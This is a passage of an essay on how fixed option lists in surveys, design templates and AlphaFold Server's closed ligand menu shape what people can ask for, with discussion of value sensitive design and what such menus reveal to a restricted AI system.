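Two other experiments found little or no effect. Narine, Kaplan and Morrison (2023), in *Comparing Select-One Versus Select-All-That-Apply Response Options*, gave 1,362 online participants a gender question that accepted either one answer or several, with or without a box for their own term. Neither change affected the pattern of answers or the time people took, and only three people wrote anything in the box. The extra options therefore did no detectable harm to the majority, which matters to statistical agencies.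 Just over 20 participants reported a gender that differed from their sex at birth, too few to show whether the options helped this minority, as Narine and colleagues acknowledge.

Holtzman and Saperstein studied many more of the people concerned, and the effects were still small. In their first sample, 4 per cent wrote in their own term when the question about current gender offered "woman" and "man", and 6 per cent did when it offered "female" and "male". Mistakes that people later corrected were also more common with "female" and "male" (nine against two), but these numbers are too small to support much. In the general sample, the wording made no reliable difference. Both versions let people write in an answer, so nobody had to misdescribe themselves to finish. This may be why the effect was much milder than in the experiments that removed the answers people would have given.

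### What a blank box costs

One drawback of open questions, the obvious alternative to lists, is that many people skip them. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 open questions from more than 40 online surveys between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18 per cent of people skipped them, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for questions with a list.

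Skip rates varied widely around the average. Only 3 per cent of Democrats skipped a question about whom they wanted as their party's candidate in 2020, while 52 per cent of those asked skipped a Pew question about further measures that would reduce inequality between Black and white Americans. The amount of thought a question required mattered most. The typical skip rate was twice as high for moderately demanding questions as for easy ones, and three times as high for the hardest. People also skipped more questions on phones than on computers. Whether the subject was political made no clear difference overall.

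These gaps can distort the result if the people who skip open questions are mainly those with little time or little confidence in writing, because the answers then underrepresent them. This weakens any claim that unprompted answers are the true ones. But a list that brings non-response down to 1 per cent hides the fact that some people have no opinion. They tick an option when they would have left an open box blank, just as people judged laws they had never heard of.

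The second drawback of open questions is the expense of sorting what people wrote. Geer argues that closed questions came to dominate surveys because of this expense, not because of any proven weakness in the open answers. Even trained staff disagree about categories. When three Pew Research Center researchers sorted the 92 questions by length, difficulty and political content, all three agreed only about half the time, though at least two agreed in more than 90 per cent of cases. According to Haaland and colleagues, large language models can now sort text more cheaply.

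A list suits some purposes better, whatever its drawbacks. Participants in the study by Scheuerman and colleagues worried that a dating app could not match people by free text, and for that app, those who were not non-binary preferred the tick boxes to the text box. Other participants liked the text box because it would make their data harder to use.

Pew Research Center describes a compromise in which researchers ask an open question in a small pilot study and build the list from the most common answers. With this method, Schuman and Scott's respondents would not have been given a list of four problems that hardly anyone had in mind. It helps people with unusual answers less, because their answers will be uncommon in the pilot too. Question order also matters, because people who have just answered closed questions on a subject are much more likely to repeat those ideas when an open question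 follows. A comment box at the end of the materials template would therefore collect suggestions from people who had just been thinking in terms of its three goals. Designers who want to know what a list is missing should ask an open question before showing it.

### Effects that reveal no belief

The size of a list's effect on answers does not show what its designers believed. Schuman and Scott's list changed more answers than Pew's did, but they included pollution and legalised abortion because they expected almost nobody to name them. A reader who assumed the list showed what they thought Americans worried about would conclude the opposite of what they believed.

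The order of options may also express an assumption without measurably changing what people report. Many surveys put "male" before "female", an order that neither the alphabet nor the size of the two groups explains. Holtzman and Saperstein think this convention reinforces a social hierarchy, and they recommend changing it even though it altered no answers in their samples. Their experiment was not designed to test that interpretation, which depends on history and custom.

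Experimenters compare the answers people give to different versions of a list, and the results don't depend on why each version was written. Pew would still have got 58 per cent if its pollsters had picked the same five issues from earlier surveys, from the candidates' speeches or at random.

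## Design studies: value sensitive design as a remedy

Designers who know that a list can express assumptions and change answers can use *value sensitive design* to try to write a better one. In this method, a design team finds out what matters to the people its product will affect and builds the product with that in mind. Batya Friedman, who classified the biases of computer systems with Helen Nissenbaum, first used the name in 1996. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method's roots to a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible system design.

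The developers of value sensitive design have changed their definition of a value. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) includes whatever a person or group considers important in life, from friendship and clean air to morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) keeps the reference to what is important in people's lives but adds "a focus on ethics and morality".

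### Three investigations and two kinds of stakeholder

A team that follows the method moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In a *conceptual investigation*, it works out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what the team means by each. Definitions matter because people can use the same word for different things. The 2006 chapter contrasts two meanings of "trust". Some security specialists call a system trustworthy if it performs as expected, while Friedman and colleagues think of trust as a relationship between people, in which someone is vulnerable to others but believes they will not do harm.

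In an *empirical investigation*, the team studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. It might ask how they rank competing values, or check whether they do what they say they do. A *technical investigation* examines which values the technology's mechanisms support or hinder. For example, blurring the picture on an office video link protects the privacy of the person at the desk but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in. The team can use such findings to judge an existing product or to design a new one.

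For the materials template, the conceptual work might include deciding whether "safe" means safe to handle as a powder or safe in the finished product. The empirical work would include consulting the people who handle the powder. A technical check would show whether choosing "no lead or cadmium" keeps those metals out of the results.

The method also distinguishes *direct stakeholders*, who use a system, from *indirect stakeholders*, who feel its effects without using it. Researchers designing a phone app for bus passengers identified the drivers as important indirect stakeholders. One person can be both. A city planner who runs a simulation of new roads is a direct stakeholder, and an indirect one if the city builds the roads near the planner's home.

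This distinction partly answers Winner's complaint about neglected groups. But almost anyone might be an indirect stakeholder in a new material, including people living downstream of a mine. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly, especially where there is a moral issue, and to large groups it affects somewhat. They also warn that junior employees may need a safe way to raise concerns.

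### Cookies and consent in a web browser

Friedman and her colleagues use a redesigned web browser as an early proof of concept. The redesign dealt with cookies, small files that websites store on a visitor's computer and can read on later visits. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59 per cent of websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a poll from the same year, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to ask.

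The team first defined informed consent online, drawing partly on ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. It settled on five conditions. Users must receive accurate information about the likely benefits and harms, and must understand it. They must act voluntarily, be capable of giving consent, and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, with the freedom to withdraw later.

The team then used these conditions to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies between 1995 and 1999. Both browsers had improved by showing users more about cookies and giving them more ways to refuse them. But neither explained the possible harms and benefits of a particular cookie. Internet Explorer users had to individually decline third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site they are visiting. In 1999, as in 1995, both browsers accepted every cookie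 by default without telling the user.

Next, the team added a sidebar to Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Each time a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in the sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it.

Trials during development revealed a problem the five conditions had not covered. People who have to answer many trivial requests may stop paying attention before an important one arrives, or accept or refuse everything by rote. The team therefore added a sixth condition, that obtaining consent should distract people as little as possible from what they are doing. The study of users thus changed the definition of consent as well as the browser, which is the sort of back-and-forth the method is meant to encourage.

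The team released its changes as a Mozilla plug-in, which shows that the redesign was technically feasible. The evidence that it worked is limited because Friedman and colleagues tested it themselves against their own criteria, and their account includes no figures comparing how well people understood or controlled cookies before and after. The sidebar added an entry only when a site set a cookie, so by itself it notified users without first asking their permission.

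### Value dams and flows

*Value dams and flows* is a rule for choosing a product's features when stakeholders disagree. The team first removes *value dams*, the features that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. Of the features that remain, it favours *value flows*, those that many people want. Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10 per cent, and they describe the right figure as an open research question.

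Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues used this rule in *Value Tensions in Design* (2007), a study of a large software company that was building a shared store of code and technical knowledge. Employees who asked or answered questions there had reason to care about their reputations. The team applied the rule to technical features, such as anonymous posting, and to management policies, such as whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. It made sense to consider the two together because, as the dispute over The Coordinator showed, the effect of a record on employees depends partly on what their managers do with it.

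Another team showed patients rough models of several security measures for heart implants, including a bracelet printed with the implant's password and a tattoo of the password visible only under ultraviolet light. The team then used the rule to eliminate measures that patients found objectionable. A simple majority vote could have imposed an unacceptable measure on a minority. A dam in effect gives a small group a veto, which is most useful for features that people cannot easily avoid.

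Suppose that the designers of the materials template had applied the rule to an early draft of its constraint slot. In this draft, "no constraint" is preselected, and the other options are "low supply-chain risk" and "lowest ingredient cost". During interviews, technicians suggest adding "no lead or cadmium". The designers then survey 80 researchers who will fill in the template, 12 technicians who will grind and heat the powders, and 8 buyers who will order the ingredients. They set the dam at 8 per cent. All the numbers in this example are invented:

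| Feature | Want it | Strongly oppose it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option: "lowest ingredient cost" | 46 | 9 | Drop |
| Option: "no lead or cadmium" | 58 | 1 | Add |
| Option: "low supply-chain risk" | 61 | 2 | Keep |
| Option: "no constraint" | 55 | 3 | Keep |
| Default: "no constraint" | 35 | 12 | Replace |
| Default: "low supply-chain risk" | 52 | 5 | Adopt |

The designers drop "lowest ingredient cost" even though 46 people want it, because nine technicians strongly oppose it. Lead is cheap, and the technicians would be the ones breathing the dust. The designers add "no lead or cadmium" to the list. All eight buyers and four of the researchers also strongly oppose the old default, because they have seen projects fail when an ingredient became unobtainable. The designers replace it with "low supply-chain risk", and the slot now matches the finished template.

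This result depends on decisions the designers made before counting any answers. With a 10 per cent threshold, "lowest ingredient cost" would have stayed. It would also have stayed if they had surveyed 180 researchers instead of 80 and none of the extra 100 had objected, because nine objections out of 200 is only 4.5 per cent. Counting each group separately would solve this problem, since nine of the 12 technicians object however many researchers take part.

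The finished slot is still designed for an industrial buyer. The five people who strongly oppose the new default are too few to stop it, though they can change the setting for their own requests. Nobody from a village workshop took part, so nobody suggested a local repair option. The designers have replaced some guesses about their colleagues with evidence, but the list still reflects their judgment about whom to ask.

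The rule may also fail to produce an answer, because some people can oppose leaving an option out as strongly as others oppose including it. Multiracial families and civil rights groups disagreed about whether the US census should let people choose more than one race. If 10 per cent of stakeholders strongly oppose a single-choice question and a different 10 per cent strongly oppose a multiple-choice one, the value dam rule excludes both versions, but the census must still use one of them or drop the question.

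### A fixed list of values

Value sensitive design is a method for questioning designers' assumptions, but it can have assumptions of its own. The 2006 chapter includes a table that defines values that often matter in system design. A team that only works through the table is limited to the values it lists, as a user is limited to the options in a menu.

*Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known form of this criticism. Le Dantec and colleagues argued that values depend on their setting, that early value sensitive design worked too much from the top down, and that designers need to learn what users care about in their daily lives. Alan Borning, one of the method's developers, and Michael Muller partly accepted this in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012). They proposed toning down the claim that some values are universal. They also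 wanted designers to describe their own backgrounds and perspectives, so that readers could take these into account.

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that any such list is incomplete and that people can misuse it to favour the values it contains over others that matter as much. They still think a list helps newcomers get started and can persuade sceptical colleagues that values are a proper concern of engineering. They recommend combining it with methods that let stakeholders raise values themselves. In one project, for example, homeless young people wrote stories about how a mobile phone might affect their safety.

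The prayer study shows what a team can learn when it doesn't start from a list of values. Eight Korean Christians kept diaries of their prayers for two weeks, and Kwon and colleagues identified four values in what they wrote and said: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then designed four imaginary AI aids to prayer and showed them to 21 people, who often felt that the presence of AI in itself made prayer less authentic. Kwon and colleagues concluded that designers should treat leaving AI out as a legitimate choice. A team that began with more familiar values, such as privacy and trust, might not have asked whether people wanted a prayer app before designing a secure one.

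Fixed lists remain popular because they are quicker than such studies. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) present 24 cards, each pairing a value with questions and examples about possible harms. They drew the values partly from value sensitive design's standard list and removed those they considered too abstract or too narrowly technical to help designers.

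A list of values is easier to go beyond than the options in a closed template, because designers can still mention a value that has no card. In practice, though, they may rarely do so, just as voters in the 2008 election poll rarely named an issue that was not on the list.

### Which values should win?

Even a complete list of values would not tell a team what to do when those values conflict. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value sensitive design needs an ethical theory to settle such conflicts but does not supply one. Interviews and surveys can show what people value, but not which of their values should prevail. Brey (2009) classifies the method as part of computer science, specifically information systems design, rather than ethics, which may explain why it does not settle the question.

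The method's developers acknowledge this problem. In the 2006 chapter, they accept that facts alone do not imply what ought to be done, and ask whether moral values, such as a right to privacy, should outweigh preferences about appearance. They leave the answer to each project's conceptual investigation. The 2017 survey concedes that how to balance competing values "is not obvious" and adopts the motto "progress, not perfection".

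The value dams and flows procedure can reach a good decision for the wrong reason. In the invented survey, the designers drop "lowest ingredient cost" because nine people strongly oppose it. Someone who thinks that no saving justifies poisoning a technician would drop it even if nobody had objected. Someone who weighs harms against benefits would want to know how many people the dust would harm, how badly, and what else the laboratory could do with the money. The procedure protects the technicians only because they know that lead dust is harmful, and if they hadn't known, the option would have stayed on the list.

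A defender of the method could reply that colleagues have to agree on a product even when they disagree about ethical theory. A stated rule at least lets others see how the team decided and challenge the threshold or the choice of participants. This is a reasonable defence if the team publishes both the threshold and how it chose participants, though it does not show that the decision is right.

Another way to limit the problem is to separate designers' own values from those a project has publicly committed to. Borning and colleagues did this with a computer simulation of land use and transport. The designers tended to favour environmental protection, but the project had committed to representing different views fairly, including those of people who cared more about economic development. The team scheduled regular reviews to check that it was keeping this commitment. The reviews made it harder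 for the designers to favour one goal unnoticed when choosing what the simulation would display, though they could not settle which goal matters more.

### Does the method change products?

In October 2017, an online search by Friedman and colleagues found more than 3,500 works containing the phrase "value sensitive design". There is much less evidence that the approach leads to better products, and most of that evidence comes from the products' own designers.

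Friedman and colleagues report that the features and policies of the software company's knowledge store together addressed concerns about reputation, both for employees who contributed and for those who asked questions. Friedman helped to design the store, and the published accounts of the browser and the land-use simulation also come from their designers. Such reports are good evidence of what a team did and why, and the designers may well be right that the method helped. But they cannot show what an equally careful team would have built without the method.

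Recent studies of software teams suggest that the main obstacle to acting on concerns about values is often a lack of power rather than a lack of methods. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) reviews earlier work and notes that researchers often evaluate tools for thinking about values in laboratories or classrooms. In companies, whether anyone acts on a concern depends less on methods than on business priorities, managers' support and who has the authority to make decisions.

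Wong describes a conversation in 2018 with a designer he calls Francine, who worked for a large software company. She and her colleagues learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families and wanted help with its installation of the company's software. They drafted a letter of objection, and Francine felt that her immediate manager supported them. A senior executive replied, in effect, "do your job", and management hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine had identified the problem and raised it, as methods like value sensitive design encourage designers to do, but this did not stop the company from providing the help.

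This is one person's recollection, and it concerns a client more than a design. But the Utah officials Waldman studied faced a similar limit, because their new computer system did not allow any change to the gender question. Interviews with stakeholders would not have changed the system, though a requirement to consult them before the state signed the contract might have.

Wong wants researchers to redesign organisations' procedures as well as their products. Many companies already review new products for privacy and security. A similar review of menus could require somebody to justify each option when it is added and again every few years. This would probably have caught the questions about gender and age on South Carolina's swimming-pool form, which nobody could explain. Managers would still have to be willing to act on the results.

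Studies of tools for AI designers have mostly measured what designers think of them. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues first tested the 24 cards as part of a website with 30 designers, who valued the content but found it inconvenient to leave their usual software. The team then moved the toolkit into a digital whiteboard program that many designers already use, and studied 12 designers working with it. They report that the toolkit was clear, encouraged designers to reflect on values and helped them anticipate harms. These findings come from a survey, interviews and a design exercise, so they do not show that any finished product changed.

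A related study suggests that designers may find it easier to recognise harm than to describe a good outcome. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), 18 designers each chose one value and had 20 minutes to design an imaginary AI product around it, using generative AI. They were quicker to notice possible harms than to explain how the product would fulfil their chosen value. The researchers, who describe value sensitive design as "a contested and unevenly adopted framework", did not ask the designers to follow it in full.

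If this pattern holds for menus, asking designers "who could this list hurt or leave out?" may work better than asking which values it should promote. Some participants also worried that the assumptions of their AI tools could pass into their designs. A team that asked a language model to draft the options for a materials template would face the same risk, and the template could contain an assumption that no one on the team held.

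The four prayer aids in the study by Kwon and colleagues were meant to provoke discussion, not to become products, so they provide no evidence about whether the method improves finished software. Stronger evidence would require several teams to design a menu for the same task, with some randomly assigned to use the method. People outside the teams could then try to make the requests they needed, and the researchers could count how many found no suitable option.

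## A scientific AI with a fixed menu: AlphaFold Server

AlphaFold 3 has been available both with a fixed menu and without one. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced the model in May 2024. At first, outside scientists could use it only through AlphaFold Server, a website with a closed list of small molecules. Six months later, Google DeepMind released the model's code, which accepts molecules not on the list.

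### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and they do much of their work by binding to other molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts where the atoms in a given set of molecules sit when the molecules come together. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that it handles nearly all the types of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. These types include proteins, DNA, RNA, ions, chemical modifications and *ligands*, which are small molecules, including many drugs, that bind to proteins.

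Like MatterGen, AlphaFold 3 starts from random positions and refines them step by step. It also estimates how wrong each part of its prediction may be. Kahn (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* that in the companies' own tests, AlphaFold 3 accurately predicted 76 per cent of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier software.

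AlphaFold 3 is a fair example of a domain-restricted AI. Its developers trained it on molecular structures. It takes in molecules and returns coordinates. Kahn contrasts it with language models for biology, which people can ask in ordinary words for a compound with particular properties. Users cannot tell AlphaFold 3 what a molecule is for or who needs it. But like MatterGen, it is a modest example, because it only predicts structures and makes no plans.

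### The input form

*A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server*, from an online course by EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, describes the form. The user types or pastes a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and enters DNA and RNA in the same way. The user chooses ligands, ions and modifications from a list. To modify a protein, the user clicks on a letter in its sequence and picks from the options that appear. The form is therefore a template that combines typed values with option sets.

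Another page of the course, EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server*, describes most of the listed entries as "biologically common". The ligands include ATP, which carries energy in cells, and chlorophyll. Users can also add metal ions, the sugars most often attached to proteins, and common chemical changes to proteins, DNA and RNA. The server supports nothing outside the list, so the menu has no "other" option.

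Suppose Amira, a university pharmacologist, wants to see how ibuprofen sits inside CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks it down. In AlphaFold Server, she can paste in the enzyme's 490 amino acids and pick haem, the iron-containing group the enzyme needs to work, from a list. The list contains no drugs like ibuprofen, so she can only run the prediction without it.

EMBL-EBI reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of submitted jobs fail. Like NLMenu's "0% failure rate", that figure excludes requests that users can't submit through the form, such as Amira's.

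The server also limits how much people can submit. It allowed 10 jobs a day at launch and later 20, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The limit was 30 by July 2025, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, and EMBL-EBI's guide still gave 30 in June 2026. Each job can contain up to 5,000 tokens, with each amino acid, DNA letter or ligand atom counting as one token.

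The daily limit mainly affects research that needs many jobs. Testing every pair among 100 proteins takes 4,950 jobs, which would require 495 days at ten a day or 165 days at 30, while someone with one pair needs a few minutes. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the server would suit a cell biologist interested in a particular interaction, but not researchers who develop new methods and need to run calculations in bulk.

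A laboratory can partly get round the daily limit by using several people's accounts. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* estimated that a dozen students with accounts could run 7,000 structures a month. Ibuprofen would still be unavailable, because extra accounts don't add molecules to the server's list.

Anyone with a Google account can use the server for free, but only for non-commercial purposes. Users may publish and adapt their results if they state the terms that apply. They may not train similar models on the results or use the results in docking or screening programs, which test how well candidate molecules fit a protein. This last restriction means Amira may not get around the menu by taking the enzyme's structure from the server and fitting ibuprofen into it with other software.

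Google DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, but the server remains available, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026.

### The same model without the menu

Mintlify's *Specifying Ligands and Modifications* describes three ways to enter a ligand in the code that Google DeepMind released on 11 November 2024. Users can give a code from the Chemical Component Dictionary, the Protein Data Bank's catalogue of molecules. They can also supply their own full definition of the molecule, or write it in SMILES, a notation that puts a chemical structure on one line of text (ibuprofen is `CC(C)Cc1ccc(cc1)C(C)C(=O)O`). A SMILES string is a typed value, like a protein sequence, so Google DeepMind could allow ligands outside the list without letting people write requests in their own words.

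| | AlphaFold Server | Downloadable code |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins, DNA and RNA | Typed sequence | Typed sequence |
| Ligands | Picked from the list | Dictionary code, SMILES or the user's own definition |
| Who can use it | Anyone with a Google account | Researchers at non-commercial organisations whom Google approves |
| Amount of use | 30 jobs a day | As much as the user's hardware allows |
| Commercial use of the model | Not allowed | Not allowed |

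According to Google DeepMind's *Known Issues*, the two versions use identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They differ slightly in how they search for related sequences, which the model uses as clues, and the server sometimes finds more. This made no difference in the developers' large-scale tests, although a few inputs gave better results on the server. Ibuprofen is therefore missing because the menu omits it, not because the model can't handle it, and the menu has not changed the weights.

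The comparison is less informative about how the menu affects people, because the two versions attract different users. Running the code requires a powerful graphics processor and some skill with the command line. To get the weights, researchers must also fill in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form with their name, country and organisation, then wait two or three working days for a decision. People who go to this trouble probably have more unusual requests. If they model more drugs than the server's users would with the same options, the menu may explain only part of the difference.

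The code's licence has become less restrictive since the release. The request form still lists a non-commercial licence for the code, but the code's documentation, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, now lists the Apache licence, which permits commercial use. The weights remain restricted. The documentation still describes the server as offering a more limited set of ligands and modifications.

### Why the list leaves out drugs

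Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's head of AI science, gave a commercial reason at the launch. The Decoder reports that he told *Nature* the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic already had partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, and was using AlphaFold 3 in its own work.

Kohli was explaining the restrictions in general, so his statement does not account for each missing molecule. But the absence of drugs and the ban on docking both fit his explanation closely, and an executive has little reason to invent a commercial motive for limiting a scientific tool. Isomorphic's later conduct is also consistent with that motive. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that in February 2026 the company announced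 a stronger drug discovery system and kept it to itself.

The need to limit computation is a poor alternative explanation for the fixed list of ligands. EMBL-EBI gives it as the reason for the 5,000-token limit, but Amira's drug, ibuprofen, would take less computation than ATP, which is already on the list. Ibuprofen has 15 atoms and ATP has 31, not counting hydrogen, which the model does not place.

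The evidence for a biosecurity motive is also weak. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended publishing the paper without its code by telling Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors in such decisions, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing the journal's policy on code and data, and did not say that this model was dangerous or comment on the list of ligands.

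John Jumper, who led Google DeepMind's protein team, was less concerned about the risk. According to Kahn, he said the two companies had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety. They had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed any additional risk that AlphaFold 3 would help someone make a biological weapon. Jumper had an interest in presenting the model as safe, but his account makes it harder to argue that fear of biological weapons determined the list.

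The server has at least one biosecurity check, which applies to typed sequences. A job can fail if its sequence closely resembles one from a virus on a restricted list. The designers could therefore block particular dangerous sequences and accept the rest. In principle, they could have done the same for ligands by accepting any molecule except known poisons. They may have found a short list of permitted ligands easier to maintain, or easier for beginners to use, but neither Kohli nor Jumper offered these reasons.

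Researchers objected to the list within days. An open letter to *Nature*, which Dunbrack helped to write, had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May 2024. It mainly criticised the journal for publishing the paper without code, but also objected to the daily limit and the lack of "novel organic molecules akin to chemical probes and drugs". One of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict how such molecules bind, and the letter argued that outsiders could not test this.

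Anyone could check predictions for the ligands on the list, so "could not test" is slightly too strong. But these ligands are among the best-studied molecules in biology, and success with ATP is weak evidence that the model would succeed with a new compound. So the menu restricted independent checks of the model as well as its use.

Isomorphic and Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did. The letter may have hastened the release, though the timing alone isn't proof. By releasing the model, the companies showed they were willing to let approved academics study drugs under a non-commercial licence. They may have kept the server's list because the server doesn't check who its users work for. Someone at a drug company could easily open a Google account, while an applicant for the weights must name an organisation, and each copy of the weights carries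 an identifier that can help Google trace a leak.

### What the list assumes about its users

The words "biologically common" suggest that the designers pictured a biologist who studies what cells normally contain. Isomorphic Labs' publicity piece *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* supports this reading by promising biologists predictions in a few clicks, whatever their computing resources or knowledge of machine learning. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* says more broadly that "anyone can generate predictions". But the form requires users to know their protein's sequence, recognise three-letter chemical codes and enter a DNA strand in the right direction. Kahn notes that using AlphaFold 3 effectively takes a fairly good understanding of biology.

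The designers left drugs off the list even though they knew that people would want to study them. Abramson and colleagues illustrate their paper with LGK974, an experimental drug in clinical trials, bound to its target, and Isomorphic's announcement has a section on drug design. As with the two-option state forms, nobody could learn from the list alone what the designers knew.

The omission expresses a decision about which uses the company would allow. It supports Birch's emphasis on who owns and profits from a technology more clearly than it supports a theory about designers' unexamined beliefs. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the list could even embody the protection of Isomorphic's business, if its designers drew it up to protect that business and it does so. Kohli's statement makes the first condition likely. The second was plausible at launch but has become less so, since other groups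 have built comparable models. Scientific American describes one of them, the open-source Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a potential drug binds.

The list is a blunt way to separate commercial users from the rest, because it gives companies and universities the same options even though the terms of use distinguish between them. In May 2024, a researcher looking for a treatment for a tropical disease, with no company involved, had no more access to new drug molecules than a competitor of Isomorphic did. That researcher could switch to the downloadable version in November if they had the hardware and an eligible employer.

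Other gaps in the menu have nothing to do with users or profits. The server can't place water molecules, for example, because AlphaFold 3 doesn't predict them, as EMBL-EBI's *Introducing AlphaFold 3* explains. Downloading the code would help Amira but not someone who needs water molecules. Running the model without its menu can therefore show where a limit comes from, but this test works only when people outside the company can run it that way.

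### Effects beyond the server

The list can affect software that processes AlphaFold 3's results, even when the software's users never visit the server. FoldScript, a web tool from the French research organisation CNRS, draws a protein's sequence together with features of its structure, including its contacts with ligands. CNRS's *F.A.Q* says that FoldScript supports all the ligands AlphaFold 3 offers and ignores any that are not in its table, so those are missing from the drawing. The table consists mostly of nucleotides, pigments such as chlorophyll, sugars, ions and a few fatty acids.

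That statement was roughly true of the server but not of the downloadable model, which accepts almost any molecule. If Amira installed the code, predicted how ibuprofen binds and passed the result to FoldScript, the drawing would not show the drug's contacts. The server's restriction would reappear in a tool that is not subject to the server's terms and whose developers have no stake in Isomorphic's business. The developers may have had other reasons to keep their table short, but they describe it in terms of what AlphaFold 3 offers.

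The list also influenced what programmers chose to work on. ChimeraX, from the University of California, San Francisco, displays molecules in three dimensions. One of its commands shows which parts of an AlphaFold prediction are in contact, but the command could not handle ligands. Shortly after the launch, Goddard proposed a fix in *Make alphafold interfaces command work with protein + ligand predictions*, but said it was not a high priority because Google allowed only a few common ligands, such as ATP.

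This evidence is unusually direct because a developer wrote down the reason at the time, but it covers only the original decision. Goddard told ChimeraX's users about the new code the day it came out, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), yet his proposal was still open in November 2025. By then the list could no longer be the reason, and the team may have had more urgent work.

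Developers can also copy a form without copying its menu. Protenix, an open-source model based on AlphaFold 3, accepts requests in a file format very similar to the server's. Its developers recognised the limit on ligands, ions and modifications as a choice made for the server and removed all such restrictions. The Protenix documentation, *Format of the input JSON file*, lists this first among the differences between the two formats.

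Some users have used fatty acids from the server's list to imitate a cell membrane. Many proteins sit in this double layer of fatty molecules, but the server has no setting for it. EMBL-EBI mentions reports that adding 50 to 100 molecules of a fatty acid such as oleic acid to a job imitates a membrane, and may lead the model to predict the right shape for the protein. Oleic acid has 20 non-hydrogen atoms, so this takes up 1,000 to 2,000 of the 5,000 tokens. *Foldify*, an article about another web application for structure prediction, uses added fatty acids in the same way for CYP2C9, which is anchored to a membrane.

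It is less clear how much the imitation membrane improves a prediction. In *A disease resistance protein triggers oligomerization of its NLR helper*, plant scientists included 50 oleic acid molecules when they modelled a group of six proteins that inserts into a membrane. AlphaFold 2 had predicted that one end of each protein pointed inward. AlphaFold 3 did not, with or without the oleic acid, so the change came from the newer model. *Multiple LPA3 Receptor Agonist Binding Sites Evidenced Under Docking and Functional Studies* describes about 100 lipid molecules that formed something like a double layer around a receptor. The receptor's shape hardly changed, with its atoms moving by less than 0.7 ångström on average, about half the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

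Researchers who ran AlphaFold 3 on their own machines chose more realistic lipids. Real membranes consist largely of phospholipids, which typically have two fatty tails and a phosphate group, whereas oleic acid is more like a single tail. *PepMCP*, a study of peptides that break open bacterial membranes, used a local installation because it accepts custom ligands, and added 15 molecules of one phospholipid and five of another to each peptide. *Crucial Gram-positive type IV secretion system protein TraF is a structural homolog* used both the server and a local installation, but built its lipid environment on the local one, also with phospholipids.

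Although two studies can't establish what most users would choose without the list, they suggest that oleic acid was often a substitute for something the server did not offer. Akrich's point that users find ways around a script therefore holds even for a closed menu, provided its entries can be combined in ways the designers did not plan. The server's records would misrepresent what these users wanted, because they would show requests for dozens of oleic acid molecules at a time and none for a membrane.

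## What a menu tells a restricted AI about people, and what the alternatives tell it

An AI system trained on AlphaFold Server's request log would wrongly learn that biologists are especially interested in oleic acid, because oleic acid is one of the few ligands on the server's menu. A system that never receives the log can't make this mistake. How much a menu reveals about people to the AI system behind it therefore depends on what the menu contains, what reaches the system, and when.

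### Why no task is free of people

When discussing the difficulties of their proposal, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a task that seems independent of people contains a little information about the motives behind it. The transit network is an obvious case, because people will ride on it. Kumar and Garrabrant think even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers adapted them to represent practical human problems. They also cite research by Rohin Shah and colleagues on preferences that a machine could infer from the state of the world. For example, if a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the people who walk through the room have probably taken care not to knock it over.

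A menu is similar evidence. The materials template offers three goals because somebody made the effort to get data on those three properties.

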